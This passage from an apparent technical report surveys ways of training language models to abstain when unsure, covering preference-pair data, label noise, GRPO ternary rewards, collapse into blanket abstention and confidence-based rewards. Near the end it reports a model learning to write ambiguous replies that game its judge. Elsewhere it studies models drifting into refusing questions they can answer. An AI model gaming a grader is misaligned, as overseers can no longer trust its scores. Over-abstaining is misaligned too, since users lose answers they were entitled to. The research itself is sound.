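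## Why do these methods need curated data, and how much?

Preference training for abstention takes a lot of computation to label the data, and developers have to repeat much of it for each model. But the training doesn't always need a large, carefully curated dataset, as critics often claim. In some experiments, 10,000 preference pairs or fewer were enough, and researchers labelled very little by hand because they started from questions that already had answers.

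### What the experiments used

| Study | Questions labelled | Answers sampled per question | Preference pairs | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 87,622 | 10 | Not stated | String search for the listed answers |
| Xu and colleagues, mathematics | 12,000 | Several | Up to 12,000 | Calculator, or agreement among answers |
| Xu and colleagues, TriviaQA | 20,000 | Several | Up to 20,000 | String search |
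| Sun and colleagues | Drawn from three datasets | 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 | String search and GPT-4o |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | 10,000 | 10 | 13,785 | Listed answers and a simulated listener |
| Trust-Align | About 10,000 | None needed for the labels | About 19,000 | Reference answers and documents |

Cheng and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 87,622 training questions, about 876,000 in total, before any training began. They sampled about 149,000 more for their TriviaQA and Natural Questions test sets. Because they labelled the training questions separately for five models (three sizes of Llama 2, plus Mistral and Baichuan 2), those questions required about 4.4 million answers across all five. They then sampled again from the fine-tuned model to build the preference pairs.

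A person checking one answer every ten seconds would need about 2,400 hours to check the first 876,000. A string search takes no human time, but it relies on TriviaQA's questions and answers, which people had already written for another purpose. For arithmetic, Xu and colleagues needed no human-written questions or answers. A program generated the numbers, ChatGPT wrote hundreds of question templates, and a calculator supplied the answers.

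The new human work in Sun and colleagues' labelling was the 100-example check on GPT-4o. That sample is large enough to reject a poor automatic judge but too small to measure a good one precisely, since the true rate of agreement with people could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

### How results change with the number of pairs

Sun and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on three different numbers of pairs, keeping the share of abstention examples at 70%.

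| Pairs | Overall accuracy | Answerable questions correct | Abstention recall | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.8% | 32.5% | 77.1% | 40.7% |
| 5,000 | 64.1% | 63.7% | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| 10,000 | 56.2% | 61.0% | 46.8% | 60.0% |

With 1,000 pairs, the model learned to abstain but not when to do so. The figures imply that it abstained on about 59% of the questions it had the information to answer, compared with 21% after training on 5,000 pairs. With 1,000 pairs, its overall accuracy was barely above the 46.2% it had before training, when it never abstained. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" therefore seems to take far fewer pairs than teaching it when to say it.

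The drop at 10,000 pairs is harder to explain. Sun and colleagues suspect that the larger dataset contained more noise, but if the same procedure made all the pairs, the share of bad ones should have stayed about the same. They report only one result per size. They also explored the loss weights and the share of abstention examples using 5,000 pairs, so those settings may suit that size better than 10,000. The experiment shows that a few thousand pairs can be enough, but it is weak evidence that more would do harm.

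In another test, they trained on 4,500 examples from ConFiQA, where some passages contain deliberately false information. Abstention F1 exceeded 81%. This task may be easier than judging ordinary search results, because the altered passages could share features. All these experiments used question-answering benchmarks. An assistant that has to abstain properly in many languages, on many subjects and in long conversations may need much more data.

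### Labels made for another model

Cheng and colleagues tested whether one model's labels would work for another by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat. They used SFT, so the test is relevant to the labels used to build preference pairs but not to DPO or PPO themselves.

| Labels made for | Correct | Abstained on unknown | Abstained on known | Wrong | Truthful rate |
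|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% | 74.8% |
| Mistral | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% | 69.0% |
| Baichuan 2 | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% | 61.9% |

When trained on Baichuan's labels instead of its own, the model gave fewer than a third as many correct answers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model needs labels based on its own knowledge. Otherwise, they argue, it may learn to recognize patterns in the questions rather than use that knowledge.

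The result supports a weaker conclusion because the Mistral and Baichuan datasets also labelled many questions unknown, as the researchers point out, and that would make any model more cautious. The signal-detection measure used earlier to compare SFT with DPO can separate this general caution from a reduced ability to tell known questions from unknown ones. The distance between the two kinds of question is about 1.2 standard deviations with Llama's own labels, 1.1 with Mistral's and 0.95 with Baichuan's. Mistral's labels therefore mostly made the model more cautious, while Baichuan's also made it somewhat worse at telling the two kinds apart.

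The borrowed labels probably worked this well partly because models of similar size tend to know the same popular facts. All three can probably name Clara Schumann's husband, but they are more likely to differ in whether they know where she is buried. A fairer test would give all three datasets the same share of unknown questions. If most of the loss then disappeared, a developer could start from another model's labels and resample only the questions near the boundary between known and unknown.

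Borrowing the responses may be more harmful than borrowing the labels. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write more factual answers. It labels each sentence as true or false, then ignores the false sentences in chosen responses and the true ones in rejected responses. The table shows the share of true content according to two automatic evaluators, ANAH-v2 and FactScore. FactScore is the more independent check because ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data.

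| Source of the responses in the pairs | ANAH-v2 | FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 itself | 77.5% | 25.6% |
| Another model, InternLM2-7B | 59.4% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1, with a reference document for the chosen responses | 39.4% | 16.2% |

In the last version, the model was given a relevant document when it wrote the chosen responses, which should have made them more accurate. But training on them made the model worse than it was without training. Its answers to the test questions went from 461 true sentences to 877, but also from 476 false ones to 1,347. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model got worse because the chosen and rejected responses were written from different prompts.

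Another possible cause is that the chosen responses contained facts the model didn't know, so it learned to give more detail than its knowledge supported. A curator who improves the chosen responses with facts from an answer key, such as "Bonn", runs the same risk and could make the dataset worse for training.

### When labels go out of date

Training can change what a model knows, which makes earlier labels of its knowledge outdated. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on arithmetic, its accuracy rose from 36.1% to 52.4%. This means the model answered at least 16% of the test questions correctly after fine-tuning but not before. Labels made before training would still mark many questions like these as unknown.

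The problem is probably smaller for trivia, because the chosen answers come from the model itself and should add few new facts. Cheng and colleagues did not test how many of their labels changed during training. Labels are likely to change more when a developer releases a new version of the model trained on different text. The developer can still use the questions and answer key but needs to check the labels. Fully relabelling 87,622 questions for each of four releases would take about 3.5 million answers a year.

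A developer could first test whether this is necessary by resampling 400 questions and requiring the model to answer each one, so that abstentions don't count as lost knowledge. If 10% of the labels had changed, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

### Finding enough of each kind of question

The pairs have to include both questions the model can answer and questions it can't. Otherwise, the model can satisfy every pair by always answering or always abstaining. The ratio of the two kinds also matters. With Cheng and colleagues' threshold, about 55% of TriviaQA questions count as unknown to Llama 2. If the pairs kept that ratio and the model couldn't distinguish known from unknown questions, the DPO optimum with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of abstaining by about 7.

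Only a quarter of the Natural Questions test set counts as known to Llama 2 at a threshold of 1.0. To get equal numbers of known and unknown questions from a similar source, a developer would have to discard about half of the labelled questions.

Building the dataset takes many more questions and sampled answers when one kind of question is rare. Sun and colleagues need questions that the model can answer from memory even though the retrieved passages don't help. In Natural Questions, these make up only 40 of 3,610 test questions for Llama 2 7B, or 1.1%. Finding 1,000 of them at that rate would take about 90,000 questions and 900,000 sampled answers. With TriviaQA, it would take only about 10,000 questions, because nearly 10% of its test questions are of this kind.

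Without the rare group of pairs, the trained model correctly answered 47.9% of the questions that only its memory could answer, compared with 68.9% with them. It also abstained more overall, and a smaller share of its abstentions were proper. Because the dataset needs these rare pairs, assembling even 5,000 pairs may take a lot of work.

### Errors in checking the answers

All of this assumes that a program can tell whether an answer is correct. On TriviaQA, the string search disagrees with human graders about 10% of the time. If the answer key lacks the model's usual wording of an answer, all ten checks fail. If errors cluster by question in this way, roughly 10% of the labels could be wrong, or about 7,900 of the 78,899 questions in Cheng and colleagues' training split.

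Scattered errors would do more damage under a strict threshold. If the search independently rejected one correct answer in ten, a question that the model always answered correctly would have only a 35% chance of passing all ten checks. Errors probably mostly cluster, because a model that knows an answer tends to phrase it in similar ways. Either way, when the search misses a correct answer, the strict rule trains the model to abstain.

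Better answer lists reduce these errors, and another language model can check answers that are worded differently from those on the list. For specialist subjects, someone may have to write the answer key first. A hospital that wants an assistant to abstain properly on its own drug protocols can't use TriviaQA, and agreement among the model's answers won't reveal errors it makes consistently. The objection about human work is strongest here, because experts have to supply and check the answers, but they need to do this only once per question, and developers can then use the key to label answers from any number of models.

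### Noise from a limited number of samples

Even with perfect checking, ten answers give only a rough estimate of how often a model is right. The table shows the chance that each of three rules labels a question unknown, depending on how often the model would answer it correctly in the long run. The first is Cheng and colleagues' main rule, the second corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, and the third is the one Wei and colleagues used.

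| Long-run share correct | Unknown unless all 10 are correct | Unknown unless at least 5 of 10 are correct | Unknown only if all 256 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0% |
| 60% | 99% | 17% | 0% |
| 90% | 65% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 95% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The figures in the first column of results equal 1 − p¹⁰, and those in the last equal (1 − p)²⁵⁶, where p is the long-run share of the model's answers that are correct. The table rounds very small and very large chances to 0% and 100%. The first rule rejects many questions that the model nearly always gets right. The last rule labels a question known 92% of the time even if the model gets it right only once in a hundred attempts.

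Taking more samples doesn't correct either extreme. With 50 samples instead of ten, the all-correct rule would label the 95% question unknown 92% of the time instead of 40%. The never-correct rule becomes more permissive with more samples, because the model has more chances to be right by luck. With ten samples, it would label the 1% question unknown 90% of the time instead of 8%. At a threshold of 0.5, more samples do make the label more accurate. For a question the model gets right 60% of the time, the chance of an unknown label falls from 17% with ten samples to about 6% with 50.

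Errors near a threshold of 0.5 also do little harm for someone who minds a wrong answer as much as they value a correct one. On the 60% question, answering earns 0.2 points more than abstaining on average, so a 17% chance of the wrong label lowers the expected score by about 0.03 points. On the 95% question, answering earns 0.9 points more, so the strict rule's 40% chance of calling it unknown lowers the expected score by 0.36 points, about ten times as much. For this user, changing the threshold would help far more than drawing extra samples.

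A practical advantage of the strict rule is that sampling can stop at the first wrong answer, so a question that the model never gets right needs one sample instead of ten. With 45% of questions known, stopping early could cut computation by up to about half, but the developer would lose the counts needed to try other thresholds. Applying the 256-sample rule to all of Cheng and colleagues' questions would require generating up to 22 million answers.

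### What else improves the data

Gu and colleagues compared adding topics to the training data with adding questions about the same topics. Their full training set had 2,682 topics with three questions each. The table shows the share of sentences from the trained models that ANAH-v2 judged true.

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
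| 2,682 | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| 5,364 | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| 8,046 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

With the same number of questions, covering more topics worked better. The advantage was 4 points for the smallest datasets but only 1.5 for the middle ones, which could be chance in a test of 177 questions. Dataset size mattered more in this experiment. With every topic already covered, going from one question per topic to three raised the score by 8.5 points, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

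The choice of training topics may also matter. Gu and colleagues divided the training topics by how close they were to the test topics in Llama's internal representations. Training on the closer group gave a score of 73.4%, against 68.9% for the more distant group and about 71% for two random groups. The advantage nearly disappeared when they measured closeness with another model's representations.

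These experiments aimed to make answers more factual, and none of the pairs taught abstention. Breadth still seems sensible for abstention, because a model trained on one question about each of a thousand composers has less chance to treat a particular name as a cue for abstaining than one trained on many questions about a few composers. Asking about both Clara Schumann's husband and her grave is also useful because it shows the model that it can know one fact about a person and not another.

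General research on preference data suggests that effort is best spent on improving the chosen responses. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) ranked five responses to each prompt with a reward model and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on different combinations. With the worst response always rejected, improving the chosen one from low to best quality raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, from 25.8 to 36.5. The score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 when they always chose the best response and varied the rejected one.

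The difference was smaller on TruthfulQA, which is closer to this report's subject. Improving the chosen response raised that score from 56.1 to 62.2, while changing the rejected response moved it between 58.6 and 62.2. Pan and colleagues used about 42,000 prompts and averaged each result over three runs.

The advice to improve the chosen responses applies only partly to abstention. The chosen response to an unknown question is usually a fixed template, so its wording leaves little to improve, but it can be wrongly labeled as the chosen response. The rejected responses also seem to matter more than they do in general chat data, because a model learning not to give a wrong answer benefits from seeing that answer rejected. When Sun and colleagues removed either of their two kinds of wrong answer from the pairs, abstention recall fell from 65% to about 50%.

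Removing bad pairs can also help. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five public preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model scored the preferred response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They built another dataset, UltraMix, by selecting pairs from all five. It was 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, but gave better results on key benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from combining sources rather than removing bad pairs, so the result doesn't show that shrinking a dataset helps by itself.

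Their filtering method would be risky for abstention data because, where a general reward model's scores conflict with a label, the scores may be wrong. Reward models trained on generic preference data, like the one Xu and colleagues tested, often score a wrong answer above an abstention. Filtering by such scores would discard many of the pairs that train the model to abstain. A safer filter would check the answer against the answer key and resample the model on questions close to the threshold.

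## Can a direct reward for abstaining replace the pairs?

Preference pairs are useful when people can compare two responses more easily than they can score either one. A factual answer is easy to score if there is an answer key, so much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses neither pairs nor a learned reward model. Instead, a ternary reward gives each sampled response 1 point if it is correct, 0 if it abstains and −1 if it is wrong, and reinforcement learning trains the model to raise its average score. Xu and colleagues briefly tried the same scores with PPO in 2024.

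### How the scores become behaviour

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2024. The model samples a group of responses to each question, often eight. The advantage of each response is

(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation.

Training then proceeds as in PPO, except that the group's average takes the place of the second network that usually estimates the expected result.

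Wei and colleagues use a group of two responses, an abstention and a wrong answer, to show why abstentions need their own score. A binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so both responses score −1. The average is also −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Under the ternary reward, the abstention scores 0 and the wrong answer −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for the abstention and −1 for the wrong answer.

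The table shows the advantages in three groups of eight under the ternary reward.

| Group | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 correct, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |
| 2 correct, 1 abstention, 5 wrong | +1.60 | +0.44 | −0.73 |
| 0 correct, 1 abstention, 7 wrong | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |

An abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones in its group. This is the 50% threshold for answering, and GRPO applies it to fresh samples each time a question comes up, so nobody has to label the question as known or unknown beforehand. (Wei and colleagues describe any group with at least one correct answer as discouraging abstention, but the middle row is a counterexample.)

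### The TruthRL experiments

Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, uses GRPO with this reward. They trained models on CRAG and tested them on it and three other question-answering datasets, with and without retrieved documents. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether answers matched the reference answers.

The binary reward had eliminated Llama 3.1 8B's abstentions on CRAG without documents. With the ternary reward, the model answered 38.7% of those questions correctly and 16.3% incorrectly, and abstained on 45.0%. The next table gives the same model's averages over all four test sets with documents. The abstention figures are calculated from the other two.

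| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% | −16.4 |
| SFT on reference answers | 41.1% | 0% | 58.9% | −17.8 |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 40.1% | 11.1% | 48.8% | −8.7 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 42.9% | 7.5% | 49.6% | −6.6 |
| RLKF | 37.0% | 27.6% | 35.4% | 1.6 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% | 4.5 |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% | 25.6 |

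The ternary reward gave more correct answers than prompting and about a third as many wrong ones. The binary reward gave 8 points more correct answers than the ternary one but 29 points more errors. The ternary reward is therefore better if the harm of an error is more than about 0.27 times the benefit of a correct answer.

Wei and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, so the RLKF row shows their version of Xu and colleagues' method, applied to a newer model and different questions. Wei and colleagues' method leads by enough that modest improvements to the baselines wouldn't close the gap. The lead also doesn't depend on one judge, since the method's score on CRAG (correct minus wrong) was between 35.6 and 39.7 with each of three judges.

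The skill carried over to GSM8K, where TruthRL raised accuracy from 83.0% to 84.6% and cut errors from 16.3% to 12.7%. The model trained by SFT with "I don't know" labels abstained on 91.3% of these problems. TruthRL's results were weakest on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. Even with documents, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones was slightly below zero there for both models tested, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

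### Setting the cost of an error

The ranking behind preference pairs doesn't set the size of the penalty for an error, but a direct reward must. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error −1 and abstaining a, then answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above a threshold of (a + 1)/2. Wei and colleagues trained models with three values of a and tested them on CRAG with documents. The last column shows what their models would score if each error lost 3 points.

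| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct / abstained / wrong | Correct minus wrong | Correct minus three times wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 / 15.4 / 26.9 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 / 24.0 / 19.4 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 / 33.7 / 15.8 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a neutral reward is best. But they score the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which has the same 50% threshold for answering as the neutral reward. If each error loses 3 points instead, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining scores best, as the formula predicts. The formula is wrong about the reward of −0.5, which should be best when each error loses a third of a point. The neutral model scores slightly higher under that rule too.

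Some models respond far more sharply to a direct reward for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical entrance exam questions, and added "I don't know" as an option.

| Reward for abstaining | Granite 3.3 2B: correct / abstained / wrong | Qwen3 4B: correct / abstained / wrong |
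|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1 / 0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

The test had only about 100 questions, but the difference between the models is too big to be noise. Granite went from never abstaining to always abstaining, and most of the change came between rewards of −0.25 and 0. Those rewards put the threshold for answering at 37.5% and 50%, and Granite got about 47% of the questions right before training. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the best policy would be to answer everything at the lower threshold and nothing at the higher one. Its confidence was somewhat informative, since 71% of the answers it still gave at a reward of 0 were right. Qwen's was evidently more informative, since at 0.3 it still answered more than half of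 the questions and got 82% of those right. When a model's confidence is a weak guide to whether it is right, a developer therefore has only a narrow range of rewards between those that make it abstain too often and those that make it never abstain.

### How DPO compares

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and with four further rounds of iterative DPO. These are the averages over the same four test sets, with documents:

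| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.0% | 7.9% | 51.1% | −10.1 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 7.0% | 48.7% | −4.4 |
| Round 2 | 45.6% | 8.7% | 45.7% | −0.1 |
| Round 3 | 44.3% | 24.0% | 31.7% | 12.6 |
| Round 4 | 40.8% | 16.4% | 42.8% | −2.0 |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% | 25.6 |

After three rounds, DPO gave as many correct answers as GRPO. It did worse overall only because it still gave wrong answers where GRPO had learned to abstain. The fourth round undid most of DPO's progress, so a developer using iterative DPO would need to test the model after every round and keep the best version.

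Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to GRPO's fresh samples, which let the model keep correcting its current behaviour. That is probably part of the explanation, but the pairs they gave DPO were also poorly suited to this test. A pair ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer only if all 256 sampled answers to the question were wrong. For every other question, the pair ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. If the model got a question right once in a hundred attempts, the resulting pair would usually encourage it to answer, while the ternary reward would encourage it to abstain. The pairs also never ranked a correct answer above an abstention. Pairs built with a knowledge threshold of 0.5 would have made the comparison fairer.

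*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches without documents. It trained models on Natural Questions, and its version of RLKF used DPO instead of a reward model and PPO. The table gives results on new questions from the same source. Reliability is Xu and colleagues' score, whose weighting depends on the share of questions answered.

| Model and method | Correct / abstained / wrong | Correct minus wrong | Reliability |
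|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompting | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | −16.6 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 28.7 / 30.7 / 40.6 | −11.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ternary reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 23.4 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompting | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | −21.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 24.9 / 43.2 / 31.9 | −7.0 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ternary reward | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 | 6.8 | 26.0 |

For Llama, the ternary reward beat DPO on every measure. For Qwen, it halved the number of correct answers. DPO is well ahead on reliability for Qwen, but the ternary reward is ahead if an error subtracts as many points as a correct answer adds.

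The gap nearly disappears in *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Pan, Cai and colleagues, who studied data for DPO). They trained on 656 CRAG questions and tested on AbstentionBench, reporting results for one dataset in each of its six categories. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, DPO's abstention F1 was within 3.4 points of the ternary reward's in every category, though the Llama model answered more accurately after GRPO in all six. Most AbstentionBench questions that call for abstention have no good answer for any model, so the results are weak evidence about whether either method taught a model the limits of its own knowledge. Each figure comes from a single training run.

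### Models that stop answering

The Qwen2.5 result is a mild case of a failure that Gao and colleagues call the abstention trap. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with the ternary reward, abstentions rose and correct answers fell early in training. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response in a group then had the same score, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

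Gao and colleagues trace the trap to groups that contain only abstentions and wrong answers. Early in training, these are the most common of the groups that affect how often the model abstains. In such a group, the size of the reward for abstaining makes no difference. If a share f of the responses are abstentions, each has an advantage of

√((1 − f) / f),

because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the gap between the two scores. One abstention among seven wrong answers gets +2.65 whether abstaining earns 0 or −0.9. A developer who lowers the reward to discourage abstention therefore changes nothing on questions where the model produces no correct answer.

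Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a theory of the collapse. They prove that a model can drift toward abstaining on everything, including questions it can answer, under three main conditions:

- Answering every training question would lose points on average.
- The model decides whether to answer through a bounded internal score that all questions share, so a push toward abstaining on hard questions also affects easy ones.
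- Abstaining is a separate action that the model chooses during training.

Without the shared score, the model could adjust its decision for each question separately, and training would bring it close to the correct threshold.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model does little to prevent the collapse, because its pull weakens as the model nears total abstention. Let p be the probability that the model answers. Both the reward's push on this decision and the penalty's pull back toward the reference model are multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50%, about 0.01 at 1% and 0.0001 at 0.01%. The penalty for total abstention is also small. If a model initially answers 88% of the time, abstaining on every question moves it about 2.1 nats from the reference model. With the penalty strength of 0.001 that Wei and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used, that subtracts 0.002 points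 per question, while a model that gets 40% of its answers right loses 0.2 points per attempt.

During the collapse, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, and the remaining loss shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. The training curve therefore looks like steady improvement. A developer would notice the problem only by also plotting the share of questions answered.

According to the theory, GRPO can also override the chosen penalty. Once answers are so rare that a group of eight contains at most one, that answer's advantage is +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, regardless of the size of the penalty. Training then favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 4.5 points, the intended threshold is 82%, so the model would learn to answer many questions on which it should abstain. Subtracting the group's average without dividing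 by the standard deviation preserves the penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse.

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a training mix of questions it could and couldn't answer. They tracked 500 other questions that it answered correctly at least 94% of the time when forced to respond. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard training questions, the median stayed at 100%. The same drop happened equally fast in a 7-billion-parameter model, which then answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps before recovering.

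These experiments confirm that the mechanism exists, but their conditions were chosen to produce it. With the training mix they used, answering earned less on average than abstaining, and the model had to choose between two fixed tokens at the start of its response. The proofs don't cover an ordinary transformer that generates free-form refusals. In the experiment with a binary retrieval-augmented reward described earlier (*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*), abstaining earned as much as a correct answer, but Qwen3 8B still answered almost half of the PopQA questions.

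Even so, the condition about losing points fits the published results fairly well. The table covers eight runs with the neutral ternary reward, each tested on the kind of question it was trained on.

| Model and questions | Correct minus wrong before | Correct before and after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MedMCQA | 38.1 | 65.4% → 55.7% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CRAG with documents | 10.6 | 49.0% → 50.4% | 32% |
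| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with documents | 5.3 | 48.8% → 56.6% | 24% |
| Granite 3.3 2B, MedMCQA | −3.8 | 44.8% → 15.0% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG | −4.4 | 40.1% → 38.7% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | −16.6 | 38.7% → 34.9% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CRAG | −17.4 | 30.6% → 24.9% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | −21.5 | 23.0% → 11.9% | 83% |

The three models that began above zero abstained on at most a third of the questions after training, and the five that began below zero abstained on at least 45%. Some of this difference is appropriate, because a model that knows less should abstain more. The loss of correct answers is better evidence of a problem, but it fits the pattern less closely. Che and colleagues present the condition as necessary but not sufficient for collapse, and the two Llama runs without documents are consistent with this, since both began below zero and lost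 only a few correct answers.

### Changing the reward during training

KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, bases the reward for abstaining on a group of eight responses. If at least one is correct, abstaining scores −1, the same as an error. If none is correct, abstaining scores +1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions instead use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a group with only errors and abstentions provides no training signal. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward for every question.

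On Natural Questions, KARL raised Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers from 34.9% with the ternary reward to 42.7%, and its wrong answers from 11.5% to 16.7%, so correct minus wrong rose from 23.4 to 26.0 points. For Qwen2.5 7B, correct answers rose from 11.9% to 26.3%, but wrong answers rose from 5.1% to 24.2%, so correct minus wrong fell from 6.8 to 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues report an improvement for both models because they use the reliability score instead of this difference.

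KARL answers more often partly because its reward sets a lower threshold for answering. Suppose the other seven responses in a group all attempt an answer, each with probability p of being right. Abstaining then has the higher expected score only if (1 − p)⁷ is greater than p, which happens when p is below about 20%. That threshold suits someone who minds an error only a quarter as much as they value a correct answer. It rises as more of the group abstains, but the developer can't set it directly.

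TIAR keeps the ternary reward and changes the advantages. After GRPO calculates them, TIAR adds 1 − 2s to the advantage of each abstention, where s is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. In the group with five correct answers and two wrong ones, the abstention's advantage falls from −0.44 to −0.87. In the group with no correct answers, it rises from 2.65 to 3.65. TIAR thus strengthens the incentive to abstain in the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. Pan and colleagues report no collapse in their runs, but also little benefit. Abstention F1 was higher than with the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, about what chance would produce.

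### Rewarding stated confidence

Another way to avoid the trap is to have the model answer every question during training and state how confident it is. Wei and colleagues describe a method of this kind, RLCR, by Damani and colleagues. If c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, the reward is

1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer, and −c² for a wrong one.

A model with probability p of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of c = p. If its answer for the year Clara Schumann died has a 0.6 probability of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 points on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20 and stating 0% earns 0. The expected reward for an honest statement is p², so the model also earns more by becoming more accurate.

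Wei and colleagues object that a model stating its confidence still answers every question, so it hallucinates on questions beyond its knowledge. A developer can fix this by hiding answers whose stated confidence is too low. The same model could show an answer with 60% confidence in a pub quiz assistant and withhold it in a medical one, without retraining. A ternary reward or a set of preference pairs instead builds one threshold into the model.

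Che and colleagues recommend a similar design, but with at least slightly more weight on correctness, because the formula above gives a model that is always wrong and always states 0% no incentive to improve. They gave correct answers twice the weight. On the training mix that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering, the share of questions it answered above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's internal activations, not from its text, so they haven't shown that a model can learn to express this confidence in words.

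### What each approach demands

Both approaches start from questions with reference answers. Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 questions, more than some of the sets of pairs described earlier, although they criticize preference methods for needing large amounts of carefully curated data. With GRPO, the developer doesn't have to label those questions for each model. GRPO also avoids outdated labels, because the group of sampled answers reflects what the model can do now. When Wei and colleagues added their fixed known-or-unknown labels to the ternary reward, the correct-minus-wrong score fell from 25.6 to 23.2.

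GRPO can require fewer generated responses than building preference pairs. Pan and colleagues' GRPO run took 107 GPU-hours, with prompts of up to 16,384 tokens. It generated about 10,000 responses, over 20 steps of 64 questions with eight responses each. Labelling their 656 questions to build pairs would take about 168,000 responses at 256 samples per question, but fewer than 7,000 at ten. However, GRPO must generate and grade new responses for every run, while a developer can reuse a set of pairs to try different settings.

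GRPO depends more heavily on the grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a simple rule-based check, correct minus wrong fell to −3.6. The model abstained on 96% of the questions, answered 3.6% incorrectly, and answered essentially none correctly. If a check rejects valid answers because of their wording, the model learns to abstain rather than answer. A string search makes the same mistakes when it labels pairs, but a person can inspect those labels before training begins.

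A model can also learn to exploit the grader. Gao and colleagues had a judge model sort responses into correct, wrong and abstaining, and the trained model learned to write ambiguous responses that could pass as correct if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they didn't. The researchers now search for set phrases such as "I don't know" first and send only the other responses to the judge. Fixed pairs are safer in this respect because the model can't produce new responses to fool the labeler.

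Pairs also suit long answers better. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, a biography with nine true statements and one false one doesn't fit any category of a ternary reward. A person or a judge model can still compare it with another biography.

### Teaching the response first

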